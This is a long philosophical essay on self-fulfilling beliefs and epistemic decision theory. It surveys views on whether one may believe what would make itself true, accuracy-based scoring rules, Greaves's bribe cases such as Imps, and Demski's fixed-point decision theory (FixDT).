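If she has been confident before nine talks out of ten and sets c at 0.9, the result is 0.75. That makes her confident, so her chance of success is 0.8, and she can raise her credence to match. If she has no idea whether she will be confident and sets c at 0.5, the result is 0.55. She isn't confident at that credence, so her chance of success is 0.3, and she has to lower her credence to 0.3. The calculation leads her to an accurate credence each time, and the evidence about her past talks affects which one she reaches. But the speaker without that evidence ends up with the lower chance of success, even though a credence of 0.8 would also have been accurate.

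The post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* argues that beliefs about one's own future actions are no more special than beliefs about rain. Someone who believes they will go to the beach this evening may fall ill or change their mind, which would make the belief false. When a reader pointed to *FixDT*, the post's author replied that beliefs whose truth depends on someone holding them are a different matter, and that the post makes no claims about them. The post therefore doesn't settle the case of the speaker.

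Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* (2021), distinguish people who know what they will believe from people who don't. Someone who knows that they will believe it will rain in Canberra, and that their belief will cause the rain, already has excellent evidence that it will rain. The case is difficult when the person is still undecided. Antill raises the same puzzle in his dissertation, *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (2016). A self-fulfilling belief looks well supported once someone has it, but a person still deliberating would be correct either way, and so has no reason to believe rather than disbelieve.

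Tal and Silva test a form of evidentialism on this undecided person. On this view, a belief is rational only if the evidence strongly supports it and the person is in a position to know that it is true. The second condition is meant to handle propositions that have strong evidence but would be false if believed. Suppose a proposition is true if and only if the person believes it, and their evidence makes it exactly as likely as not. Neither belief nor disbelief has strong support, so the person should suspend judgment. But then they can tell that they don't believe the proposition, so it is false, and they should disbelieve it and can continue to do so.

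So this form of evidentialism does give the undecided person an answer. Tal and Silva object that the person must adopt an attitude knowing that they will have to give it up immediately. They also describe a proposition that is certain to be true if one's credence in it is high and certain to be false if one's credence is low. At any credence in between, its chance of being true is 0.0000001 above that credence. If "high" means at least 0.9, a person who starts at 0.5 and always moves to the current chance needs about four million corrections to reach 0.9. An evidentialist who accepts such results can no longer object that simpler forms of evidentialism tell people to form beliefs they must then abandon.

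One response is to drop the requirement of strong support and count a belief as rational if the person's evidence puts them in a position to know that it is true. Someone who knows about God's offer is in a position to know that it will rain, by believing that it will, and in a position to know that it will stay dry, by believing that instead. This version still bases rationality on evidence, but it permits either belief. It also implies that no false belief is rational, which most epistemologists reject. A weaker version avoids this by permitting a belief unless it is rational for the person to think that they are not in a position to know it. However, a one-year-old who lacks the concept of knowledge can't rationally think that about any belief, so this version would permit a one-year-old to believe anything.

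### Having a true belief and finding out what is true

Even if either belief would be true once held, neither may be rational. Suppose a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if they believe that they will be a millionaire. Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, agrees that the person can be sure of ending up with a true belief, but distinguishes the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. The person can achieve the first just by knowing that whatever they believe will be true, but the second requires them to establish whether they will be a millionaire, and the offer doesn't establish that either way.

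When a belief does not affect its own truth, the aim of having a true belief rarely conflicts with the aim of finding out what is true, because the way to make sure of having a true belief about snow is to find out about snow. But a quiz contestant whose host has promised to make any answer correct can be certain of answering correctly without having found out the answer. Antill distinguishes knowing what would be true if one held a belief from knowing what is true, and the distinction applies equally to truths about the present and the future.

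He uses this distinction against philosophers such as David Velleman, who hold that people are free to choose what to believe in these cases. His argument fits the way people normally deliberate about belief. Someone who asks whether to believe that it will rain soon ends up asking whether it will rain. In the Canberra case, the person cannot discover the answer to the corresponding question before forming a belief.

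Raleigh considers a similar objection, that rational belief depends only on what the evidence indicates to be true and not on what would happen if one held the belief. He replies with the sentence "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is raining". Someone who has heard rain on the roof but not yet formed a belief about it could have strong evidence that both parts are true. But if they came to believe the whole sentence, it would be false. It seems irrational to believe something while knowing that believing it would make it false, so a belief's effect on its own truth must matter to whether it is rational.

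The reply succeeds against the objection as Raleigh states it, but Antill's distinction can survive. A person could hold that rational belief requires finding out that a proposition is true, and also requires that believing it would not make it false. Either requirement can rule a belief out, but neither implies that one may believe a proposition just because the belief would be true. Tal and Silva's first form of evidentialism has this structure, so it forbids self-defeating beliefs without permitting every self-fulfilling one.

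Antill argues in the dissertation that when a belief is self-fulfilling, one ought to believe whatever would be best if true, rather than remain undecided. For example, if a child's belief that she will be fed prompts a parent to feed her, she ought to believe it because she is hungry. Antill calls her hunger an "optimistic" reason, since it shows that what she believes would be good. A pragmatic reason shows only that having the belief would be useful. He rejects pragmatic reasons for belief but argues that optimistic reasons can be epistemic, because a person whose belief settles a matter can determine what is true by deciding what is to be true.

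Antill's two works together support much of Garrabrant's conclusion. The person in the magic case should first ask whether it would be good to have magic, and the answer gives them an epistemic reason to believe or disbelieve that they have it. Antill describes this as reasoning about what is true, so he need not say that decision theory comes before epistemology. But he can't say that epistemology is complete in these cases before any question of what would be good comes up.

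Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness by arguing that epistemic rationality does not govern belief in self-fulfilling propositions at all. On this view, epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that are independent of the mind, not just forming true beliefs. Muralidharan argues that self-fulfilling cases should be treated separately because they differ from other cases in what it is like to form the belief, in the norms that guide a person in forming it, and in how the belief relates to the evidence.

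"Independent of the mind" must mean independent of the belief the person is forming, since a doctor can have evidence that a patient is in pain, which is a fact about a mind. Even on this reading, dependence comes in degrees. The hiker's confidence affects her chance of clearing the chasm, yet she can find the only accurate credence by correcting her errors. It would be odd if epistemic rationality did not apply to her. Muralidharan's view is more plausible if it excludes only beliefs that determine their own truth, or perhaps only cases with several fixed points.

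On either reading, the view leaves Garrabrant's argument largely intact. If epistemic rationality doesn't govern whether to believe in the magic, it can't rule out believing, and a person who wants to get the answer right needs another kind of reasoning, the obvious candidate being practical reasoning. Muralidharan can still deny that decision theory comes before epistemology, but only because the view excludes the belief in question from epistemology.

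### Adding a disjunct

Marxen's *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* (2021) argues against permissive verdicts by showing that two attractive principles clash. The first is that if it is rational to believe a proposition, it is also rational to believe the result of adding "or" and another proposition. For example, if it is rational to believe that Anna is in Paris, it is rational to believe that she is in Paris or Rome. This is a closure principle, meaning that it carries rationality from a belief to something that follows from it. The second is that it is rational to believe a proposition that is likely to be true if one believes it.

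The clash is clearest in a version of the Canberra case where God responds to only one belief. Let p be "it will rain in Canberra tomorrow" and q be "a major earthquake will hit Canberra tomorrow". God will make it rain if the person believes p, and will otherwise keep it dry. The chance of the earthquake is one in a million whatever anyone believes.

1. If the person believes p, then p is certain to be true. By the second principle, it is rational for them to believe p.
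2. By the first principle, it is therefore rational for them to believe "p or q".
3. A person can believe "p or q" without believing p, just as Carl can believe that one friend or the other has arrived without believing that it is either one in particular.
4. God responds only to a belief in p. If the person believes "p or q" without believing p, it stays dry, and "p or q" has a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

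So the two principles together imply that a belief can be rational even when the person knows it would almost certainly be false. They contradict each other only if we add that such a belief is irrational, which is hard to deny. Marxen keeps the first principle and gives up the second. He concludes that rationality is fundamentally a guide to truth that doesn't depend on what one believes, rather than a guide to acquiring true beliefs.

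In *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* (2023), Silva replies that the rationality of self-fulfilling beliefs is compatible with a compelling closure principle. He holds that at least some of these beliefs are rational to form and keep without strong evidence. If so, a person can rationally believe a proposition without sufficient evidence that it is true.

One way to reconcile self-fulfilling beliefs with closure is to apply closure only to beliefs a person actually holds. Someone who rationally believes p may then infer and believe "p or q". In the Canberra example this is safe, because the person still believes p, and so it rains. A problem arises only if closure also applies to beliefs a person is merely permitted to hold, so that permission to believe p becomes permission to believe "p or q" without believing p. We rarely need to separate the two versions. For example, evidence that Anna is in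 Paris supports "Paris or Rome" whether or not anyone believes she is in Paris.

Marxen could answer that this is what is wrong with the supposed reason to believe p. Ordinary evidence for a proposition is also evidence for whatever follows from it. The fact that p would be true if the person believed it doesn't support "p or q" in this way, which suggests that it was never evidence for p. Tal and Silva, by contrast, count facts like this one as evidence about p, because these facts are evidence about whether p is true in nearby possible situations. The dispute over disjunctions thus depends on the same question as Antill's distinction, whether knowing that a belief would be true can substitute for knowing that the proposition is true.

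### Which of these views blocks Garrabrant's argument

A view blocks the argument on epistemic grounds only if it implies that it would be irrational for the undecided person to believe in the magic. Uniqueness by itself doesn't imply this, because the one rational attitude might be belief. Tal and Silva's first form of evidentialism does imply it. The person starts without strong evidence that they can use magic, so it isn't rational for them to believe it. If they suspend judgment, they can see that they have no magic, and they should then disbelieve. They reach this result without any rule for making decisions, whether they long for magic or dread it. On this view, the argument's third premise, that someone who wants the magic should believe in it, is false as a claim about rational belief.

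Marxen's view also blocks the argument if it forbids belief wherever no independent truth supports it. If it only removes one reason for believing, then some other kind of reasoning must settle what to believe, as on Muralidharan's view. Antill's distinction between the two aims blocks the argument if we leave out his claim that people should believe what would be best if true. A person with good evidence about which belief they will form, such as the speaker who is nearly always confident, can work out a credence in the usual order, but this doesn't help people who lack that evidence.

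Each of these replies has the drawback of implying that a person can be irrational to form a belief even when they know in advance that it would be both true and welcome, and have no evidence that they will form the opposite belief. The replies also allow that the person would be better off believing, so they block premise 3 only in its epistemic sense. If Drake, Raleigh or Silva is right instead, the person may rationally believe in the magic without first having strong evidence that they can use it. If disbelief is also rational, the person still needs some way to choose between belief and disbelief.

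## Choosing credences for their accuracy

A person whose evidence permits several credences could choose among them by asking which would be closest to the truth. An epistemic decision theory uses a decision rule to select credences, treating closeness to the truth as the value to maximise. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves treated adopting a credence as an act, assumed that the agent wants only accuracy, and applied evidential and causal decision theory to the choice.

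The project bears directly on Garrabrant's claim because it makes epistemology depend on a rule for choosing, while ignoring everything the agent wants except accuracy. Someone who longs for magic and someone who dreads it would get the same advice. The project doesn't assume that people can form beliefs at will. Carr points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that talk of epistemic acts can be used to evaluate people's credences from the outside, without guiding the people who have them.

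### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule measures how close a credence is to the truth. The quadratic rule applies the Brier score, which Caie used for Alice's credences, to a single proposition. If an agent has credence q in a proposition, the loss is (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. The score is the negative of the loss, so higher scores are better. A credence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false.

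Suppose first that the chance of the proposition is r whatever the agent believes. The expected loss of credence q is then

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The second term does not depend on the agent's credence, and the first term is smallest when q = r. So an agent who thinks the chance is r will expect a credence of r to score best. A scoring rule is proper if agents, whatever their credence, expect it to score at least as well as any other, provided that the facts do not depend on the credence they hold. It is strictly proper if they expect every other credence to score worse, as they do under the quadratic rule.

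Some natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the loss is the distance between the credence q and the truth, which is 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't. A farmer who thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 then expects a loss of 0.42 from a credence of 0.7 but only 0.3 from a credence of 1. To minimize expected loss, the farmer should be certain of rain even though the evidence makes it only likely.

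For a self-affecting belief, the chance is f(q) instead of a fixed r, so the expected loss is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term measures how far the credence is from the chance it produces, so it is zero at a fixed point. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls from 1/4 when the chance is 1/2 to zero when the chance is 0 or 1. A pure observer can reduce only the first term. An agent whose credence affects the chance can also reduce the second by making the event easier to predict, and the problems in Greaves's cases arise from this ability.

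### Promotion and Leap

Greaves gives the name Promotion to her case of the insecure boss, in which the chance of promotion is 1 − q. The employee's expected loss is

(2q − 1)² + q(1 − q) = 3q² − 3q + 1,

which is smallest at q = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Since 1/2 is also the only fixed point, the most accurate credence is the one that matches its own chance.

In Leap, Greaves's chasm case, the chance equals q, so the first term is always zero and the expected score is −q(1 − q). This score is highest, at zero, only when q is 0 or 1, and lowest, at −1/4, when q is 1/2. The evidential and causal rules agree about both cases because the credence causes the chance as well as indicating it.

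Greaves had conflicting intuitions about Leap. An extreme credence is certain to match the truth perfectly, but every credence matches the chance. Carr argues that credences between 0 and 1 are rational too. In her version, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose your credence in success, conditional on this information, was 0.5 before she told you. Conditionalization is the rule that when you learn something, you should adopt the credence you previously had conditional on it. It therefore requires a credence of 0.5, which both decision rules forbid.

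Carr gives three reasons for siding with 0.5. A person could have good evidence, from past experience or even a brain scan, that they tend to stay unsure in such situations, and it would be strange if rationality required them to ignore it. The teacher's information is also perfectly balanced between success and failure, so a balanced credence seems at least permissible. And it would be odd for one body of evidence to support both certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

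A defender of the decision rules could answer the last point by saying that 0 and 1 are the best credences to adopt even though the evidence doesn't support certainty either way. But this reply concedes Carr's main point, that having accurate credences and having credences that fit the evidence are different goals.

Accuracy also gives little guidance to a person who prefers one outcome to the other. In the magic case, believing and disbelieving are both perfectly accurate. The founder who needs two of three investors has an expected loss of 4q²(1 − q)². This loss is highest at the repelling fixed point, q = 1/2, and zero at both q = 0 and q = 1, so certain failure and certain success are tied on accuracy.

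The most accurate credence is sometimes one that makes the outcome a person dreads more likely. Suppose James's climber has a 0.7 chance of clearing the gap if his credence that he will clear it is at least 0.5, and a 0.05 chance otherwise. His fixed points are 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21, and 0.05, with an expected loss of 0.0475. If he cared only about accuracy, he would choose to be nearly certain of falling, because his death would be much easier to predict than his survival. Under FixDT, which compares fixed points by the agent's ordinary utilities, he would choose 0.7.

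### When the most accurate credence misses the chance

Here, a credence is calibrated if it is a fixed point. In Promotion the most accurate credence is also calibrated, but only because the fixed point happens to be 1/2. Suppose a less insecure boss gives the employee a chance of f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The only fixed point is then 0.6, which the table compares with two nearby credences.

| Credence | Resulting chance | Loss from missing the chance | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
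|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.23875 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6125 | 0.59375 | 0.0004 | 0.2412 | 0.2416 |

The employee's best-scoring credence is 0.575. It is slightly lower than her actual chance of promotion, but holding it makes promotion a little more likely and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error. If she knows how her boss decides, she can see that her chance is 0.6125. But if she raises her credence to match, her chance changes and she ends up less accurate.

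We can check whether a fixed point has this problem by looking at how the expected score changes near it. The loss from missing the chance is smallest at a fixed point, so a tiny move away barely changes it. The loss from unpredictability, f(1 − f), has a slope of f′(1 − 2f), where f′ is the slope of f. At a fixed point p, where f(p) = p, the slope of the expected score is therefore f′(p)(2p − 1).

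In the example, this is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the employee scores better by lowering her credence. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the most accurate credence only if it is 1/2 or f is flat there. For a pure observer, f is flat everywhere, which is why accuracy and calibration seem like the same goal in ordinary cases.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied the same problem for forecasters in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Performative predictions influence the outcomes they predict. The paper shows that an expert paid according to a proper scoring rule generally earns the most on average by making a report they would not believe after making it. Under the quadratic rule, when the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and f is smooth there, it differs from the resulting chance by at most half the steepness of f at that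 report. In the employee's case, this limit is 0.25 and the actual difference is 0.0375.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that changing the scoring rule can help when there are only two possible outcomes and the report's influence is limited. If the rule penalises miscalibration heavily enough relative to how much it rewards predictable events, the best report will be as close to a fixed point as one likes. They also proved that no scoring rule achieves this when there are more than two outcomes. An alternative is to change the standard of success, so that a report succeeds if it scores best when the chances it has brought about are held fixed. With a strictly proper rule, only fixed points meet that standard. Philosophers have defended a very similar standard for belief in response to Greaves's harder cases, in which beliefs affect the truth of other propositions.

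### Bribes

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, call Imps the most troubling of Greaves's cases. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out to play. That chance is 1/2 if she is certain that the child is there and 1 if she is certain that there is no child.

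Suppose there are n children in the summerhouse and Emily's credence about each of them matches the chance. Adding up her expected losses gives

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n/4 − 1)x(2 − x).

If she believes her eyes, so that x = 1, she loses nothing on the child in front of her and 1/4 on each of the n children in the summerhouse, for a total of n/4. If she is certain that the child isn't there, so that x = 0, she loses 1 on that child and nothing on the rest. With four children in the summerhouse, her expected total is the same for every value of x. With more than four, it rises with x, so she does best with a credence of 0. For ten children, her expected loss is 1 if she denies what she sees and 2.5 if she believes it.

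Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe. The number of children needed can depend on how accuracy is measured, and Konek and Levinstein note that with exactly ten, taking the bribe does not lead to the most accuracy on every measure. But they add that for any measure, we can construct a case where taking a bribe does.

Embezzlement uses the same numbers without the causal link. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. She has also read files that support n other propositions. If the files are intact, all n are true, but if the colleague scrambled them, each is as likely to be false as true. He predicts Charlie's beliefs very reliably, and if he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, he scrambled the files with a chance of x.

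If we treat the colleague's predictions as perfect, then each proposition in the files has probability 1 − x/2, conditional on Charlie having credence x in his guilt. The evidential rule uses these conditional probabilities, so the sum is the same as Emily's. When n is greater than 4, the rule recommends that Charlie deny her colleague's guilt.

The causal rule rejects this bribe for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The files are already either scrambled or intact, and nothing Charlie now believes can change that. Whatever her credence that they are scrambled, denying the colleague's guilt lowers her accuracy by 1 without improving it elsewhere, so she should be certain that he is guilty. But in Imps, Emily's credence causes the other children to come out, so the causal rule, like the evidential rule, recommends taking the bribe.

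### Arrogance and the deliberational rule

The causal rule gives a sensible result about the colleague's guilt, but its recommendations about the files can be unstable. Suppose Charlie's credence that the colleague scrambled the files is 0.2 before she settles her beliefs. The rule then recommends a credence of 0.9 in each proposition the files support. But once she notices that she is certain of his guilt, she has strong evidence that he predicted this and scrambled the files, so her credence in each proposition should be about 1/2.

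This instability affects the main question in Arrogance. Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks people who are sure of their humility are probably arrogant, and people who suspect themselves of arrogance are probably not. Conditional on his ending up with credence q that he is arrogant, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − q. His credence is only a sign of his character and does not change it.

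On the evidential rule, the calculation is the same as in Promotion, and Dean should adopt 1/2. The causal rule treats his arrogance as a fact he can't affect, so a proper scoring rule favours whatever credence he starts with. If he starts at 0.3, the causal rule recommends 0.3, but settling on 0.3 gives him evidence that the probability is 0.7.

The same difficulty arises in decision theory, in the psychopath button case. Someone would like to rid the world of psychopaths by pressing a button that kills them all, but thinks that only a psychopath would press it. If they start out confident that they are not a psychopath, the causal rule recommends pressing, even though deciding to press is evidence that pressing will kill them.

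Deliberational decision theory adds a step to the causal rule. The agent treats her own inclination toward an option as evidence, updates her credences on it, and compares the causal effects of her options again. An option is acceptable only if it still looks best after she accounts for the evidence that choosing it provides. Dean's only stable credence is 1/2, because it is the only one he would still accept after noticing that he had it. Charlie ends up certain that her colleague is guilty and has a credence of 1/2 in each proposition in the files.

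A credence must be more than a fixed point of the response function to be stable in this sense. In Leap, a credence of 1/2 matches the chance it produces. But someone inclined to adopt it can see that adopting 0 or 1 would cause a better score, and further evidence about her inclinations doesn't change this. So the deliberational rule, like the causal rule, permits only 0 and 1 here. The table gives the verdicts on all five cases, with n greater than 4 in the two bribe cases.

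| Case | Evidential rule | Causal rule | Deliberational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement | Deny the guilt | Accept the guilt | Accept the guilt |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | Keep the initial credence | 1/2 |
| Imps | Deny the child | Deny the child | Deny the child |

The deliberational rule gives the best results overall, but it can't help with Imps because it removes instability, which isn't the problem in that case. Even if Emily fully accounts for the fact that she is about to deny the child's presence, denying it still causes her credences to be the most accurate in total. Greaves suspected that cases like Imps show a basic mismatch between our idea of epistemic rationality and any theory that judges beliefs by their results.

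Embezzlement also bears on the question of priority. Whether Charlie should believe her colleague is guilty depends on which decision theory is correct, even though her evidence is conclusive and her only goal is accuracy. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that decision rules should select credences, at least by this method.

### Judging a belief and judging its adoption

Konek and Levinstein argue that the puzzle comes from confusing how well Emily's credences fit the world with how much accuracy she would cause by adopting them. They explain the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Actions, like the man's shopping,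 should make the world fit our desires, while beliefs, like the detective's record, should fit the world.

On this view, a belief gets no epistemic credit for making itself true. If God believes there is light when there isn't, the belief is inaccurate and has no epistemic value until the light appears. Konek and Levinstein therefore judge an agent's credences by how well they describe the world as it is, compared with other credences. She is epistemically irrational if she prefers another set of credences to her own on that basis, or if her evidence means she ought to.

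Suppose Emily takes the bribe, so that she has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her and credence 1 that each of the ten others will come out. She can still see the child, and she knows her own credences. She should therefore recognise that credence 1 for all eleven children would fit the world better than her credences do, so she is irrational. If she moved to those credences, the chance that each of the ten comes out would fall to 1/2, and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5. Correcting her credences about the ten would then reduce it to 2.5, which is still more than the original 1. Konek and Levinstein accept this result. On their view, Emily prefers the other credences as a description of the world as it is, and this preference does not commit her to adopting them.

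When agents know both their credences and the chances that those credences produce, this standard permits exactly the fixed points, the credences that equal the chances they produce. An employee whose chance is 0.9 − 0.5p should have a credence of 0.6 instead of 0.575. In Promotion, only 1/2 is rational. In Leap, every credence is rational, which fits Carr's view that credences between 0 and 1 are permissible. For Alice, who gets her promotion only if her credence is below 1/2, no precise credence is rational. Konek and Levinstein accept that too, and compare Alice to someone choosing between two buttons, rigged so that the one she prefers will pay less. They think the fault in both cases lies with the world, not the standard.

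Konek and Levinstein allow that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy. They regard that as a practical verdict, like the verdict that it would be useful to believe, against the evidence, that a partner is faithful. They also point out that there is no good reason to evaluate only the adoption of credences by its effect on accuracy. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary could also improve a person's accuracy, but someone who leaves the diary unread isn't epistemically irrational.

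Konek and Levinstein need an additional principle, which they call Deference to Chance, to reach their verdict on Imps. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, people with coherent credences expect those credences to be the most accurate, so an Emily with a credence of 0 that the child is there would rate her own credences best. Deference to Chance says that if an agent is certain what the chances are but her credences differ from them, she should estimate accuracy using the chances. Emily knows there is a chance of 1 that the child is there, so she should rate her own credences as inaccurate.

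Konek and Levinstein concede that this principle has limits, and say they never claimed it was fully general. In a variant of Imps, the children might reward Emily for having a false belief about a chance, such as the bias of a coin. If she is certain of the false value, deferring to what she thinks the chances are will not correct her. Emily can still fail Konek and Levinstein's standard, because her evidence means that she ought to prefer other credences. But then the verdict comes from a norm about respecting evidence, the kind of norm that supporters of the accuracy approach hoped to explain in terms of accuracy.

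The philosopher James Joyce drew a similar distinction in 2013. As Carr reports his argument, a causal decision theorist can advise someone to take a pill that will make them choose one box in Newcomb's problem, yet still judge choosing one box irrational. Similarly, adopting some credences might be a good choice even though they are bad credences to have. Carr replies that this argument doesn't work for the handstand. Someone who becomes certain of success has coherent and perfectly accurate credences, so the only thing left to criticise is how they changed their mind, which is what the decision rule recommended.

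Joyce's distinction fits Imps better, since the state Emily reaches is easy to criticise. But the usual accuracy argument against incoherent credences does not apply to it. A credence of 0 in the child and 1 in each of the others is coherent, so no alternative is more accurate in every possible case. Emily's credences are faulty because they contradict what she sees. Joyce's approach, like Konek and Levinstein's, therefore needs a standard of evidence to explain what is wrong with the bribed state.

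### Whether rational belief aims at accuracy

Carr agrees that beliefs should match the world instead of changing the world to match them, but she thinks this undermines the whole idea of choosing credences for their accuracy. Epistemologists before Greaves used a kind of expected accuracy that ignores the effects of adopting a credence. They took the probability of each possible world from the agent's present credences and measured how close a candidate credence was to the truth in each world, even in worlds where the agent doesn't adopt it. Carr calls rules based on this quantity nonconsequentialist.

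In the handstand case, someone with a credence of 0.5 calculates an expected loss of 0.25 for keeping that credence and 0.5 for moving to 1, so the nonconsequentialist rule recommends keeping 0.5, in agreement with conditionalization. But this person knows that if they moved to 1, their credence would be perfectly accurate and the loss would be 0. The calculated loss of 0.5 therefore cannot be the expected loss of adopting a credence of 1. Carr concludes that the calculated quantity describes credence functions as abstract mathematical objects, and that nobody has explained why a person who aims at accuracy should minimise it.

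One possible explanation is that the rule is very weak, since it rules out incoherent credences only when some alternative is more accurate in every logically possible world. Carr answers that logic also links a person's credences about their own credences to the facts. Suppose someone is unsure whether they will have a particular credence in rain tomorrow. Whatever happens, being certain and right about it tomorrow would be more accurate than staying unsure. Yet the nonconsequentialist calculation assigns an expected loss of 0.25 to staying unsure and 0.5 to being certain either way. It therefore ranks staying unsure highest, even though the person could be in a state that is necessarily more accurate.

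In Imps, the nonconsequentialist rule rules out taking the bribe if Emily hasn't yet taken it. Her credence that there is a child on the grass starts at 1, so lowering it to 0 has an expected loss of 1, and the rule doesn't count any benefit from how the children in the summerhouse respond, however many there are. But the rule gives no guidance once she has taken the bribe. Carr's formula adds up a credence's accuracy across the worlds that the agent's evidence leaves open, weighting each world by the agent's credence in it. Emily's evidence leaves open only worlds with a child on the grass, and she now gives all of them a weight of 0. Every credence she could have therefore gets a total of 0, so by this formula her current credences are no worse than any others.

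Konek and Levinstein respond to an objection like Carr's with an example about birthday presents. You could make sure that your partner wants their present by buying socks and slipping them a pill that makes them want socks. You could also pay attention to what they already want. The second method will probably produce fewer perfect matches, but it is still a good way to match presents to desires in the right way. They think that epistemic norms are likewise good means to accuracy, provided that accuracy comes from fitting credences to the world.

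The comparison clarifies the distinction, but it does not fully answer Carr. We object to the pill because we care about the partner's existing wishes as well as whether the present matches the desire. If accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value, it is hard to see why accuracy a person causes should count for less than accuracy a person discovers. The phrase "in the right way" seems to introduce a second value, and Carr claims that any theory with the right verdicts will need one.

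In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) would keep a theory that judges credences by their results but give it a more limited role. They compare it with ordinary decision theory, which can recommend that a serial killer kill because it takes people's desires as given. Nobody regards this as a refutation of decision theory, since forbidding murder is the job of ethics. They hold that epistemic decision theory likewise covers how people can get the accuracy they want, while epistemology covers what they ought to believe.

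Blackwell and Drucker's own example of a bribe is Clara, an atheist scientist who can get a research grant only by becoming a Christian. She thinks the evidence strongly favours atheism, but she knows that the research would give her many more accurate beliefs. Blackwell and Drucker accept that converting would get her more of what she epistemically wants, but say that according to the true epistemology she still shouldn't convert. They apply the same answer to other bribes, so on their view Emily would best achieve her own goals by denying that the child is there, but she would be wrong to deny it. This handles Imps without any special principle about chance. However, the theory of accuracy then no longer explains why Emily should believe what she sees, so epistemologists need another explanation.

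Blackwell and Drucker also question whether scoring rules have to be proper. Suppose someone makes a slip in updating on new evidence and later notices it. Under a strictly proper rule, she expects her mistaken credences to be more accurate than any others, so correcting them looks irrational, though it obviously isn't. Konek and Levinstein faced the same difficulty in the case of the bribed Emily. One could reply that noticing the slip gives her new evidence to conditionalize on. Blackwell and Drucker answer that she may never have considered such a slip, and so may not have had the conditional credences she would need.

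If people's epistemic goals are their own, as Blackwell and Drucker suppose, people may also care about some truths more than others. If Emily gave ten times as much weight to being right about the child in front of her as to being right about each child in the summerhouse, she would still take the bribe, but only if there were more than forty children in the summerhouse.

Blackwell and Drucker, like Konek and Levinstein, thus separate choosing credences for their results from the question of what a person ought epistemically to believe. For Konek and Levinstein, the choice is practical even when the person cares only about accuracy. But someone making a practical choice has no special reason to count only accuracy. The person in the magic case could also count the value of having magic, which would break the tie between two perfectly accurate beliefs.

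## Choosing the best belief that bears itself out

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, rules out some credences on grounds of accuracy, then chooses among the rest using the agent's ordinary desires. Demski described it in *FixDT* in November 2023. He credits the name to Garrabrant and the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself, Daniel Hermann, TJ, Sahil and Martin Soto, in roughly that order. *When wishful thinking works* had described the central idea by September 2018 and also credits it to Garrabrant.

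### The two constraints

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution. A FixDT agent starts with a map b, which takes each distribution p to the distribution b(p) that the agent thinks would be correct if it held p. The map is the agent's own view of its response function. The agent then settles on a distribution that satisfies two constraints:

- The epistemic constraint is that b(p) = p, so the distribution must be a fixed point of the map.
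- The instrumental constraint is that no other fixed point has a higher expected utility.

The agent uses p itself to calculate the expected utility of holding p. This would be unreliable for most distributions, because holding them would change the chances. But at a fixed point, p is also the distribution that the agent expects to result from holding p.

Suppose the founder who needs two of three investors values getting the money at 100 and failing at 0. Her map, b(p) = 3p² − 2p³, has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, with expected utilities of 0, 50 and 100, so FixDT selects 1. With the same investors, the founder who started at 0.4 and only corrected her errors ended up nearly certain of failure. If the founder now dreads running the company, and getting the money is worth −100 to her, FixDT selects 0. The selected belief changes with her preferences, as Demski wanted for magic.

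When only one proposition matters to the agent, expected utility rises or falls linearly with the probability of that proposition. FixDT then picks the highest or lowest fixed point, so the founder would choose 1/2 only if she didn't care about the money.

One commenter pointed out that even if a fixed point exists, an agent might not reach it by deliberating. Demski answered that the epistemic constraint requires an exhaustive search or some other procedure that is guaranteed to find one. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated correction works for maps that shrink the distance between any two distributions by at least some fixed proportion. But such a map, like the hiker's response of 0.3 + 0.4p, has only one fixed point, so there is no choice for FixDT to settle.

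The epistemic constraint also rules out the bribe in Greaves's Imps case. There is a child in front of Emily whatever she believes, so every fixed point assigns probability 1 to that child being there and probability 1/2 to each child in the summerhouse coming out. This holds however much she wants the others to come out. FixDT allows the same credences here as Konek and Levinstein's standard, but it adds a way to choose when that standard allows several.

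*When wishful thinking works* argues that an agent should consider only fixed points because she can't choose any other belief for its effect on her chances and still have it. The hiker's one fixed point is 0.5, but certainty would raise her chance of clearing the chasm to 0.7. If she chooses certainty for that reason, she is reasoning as someone who thinks her chance is 0.7. Her real credence is then 0.7, which gives her a chance of only 0.58.

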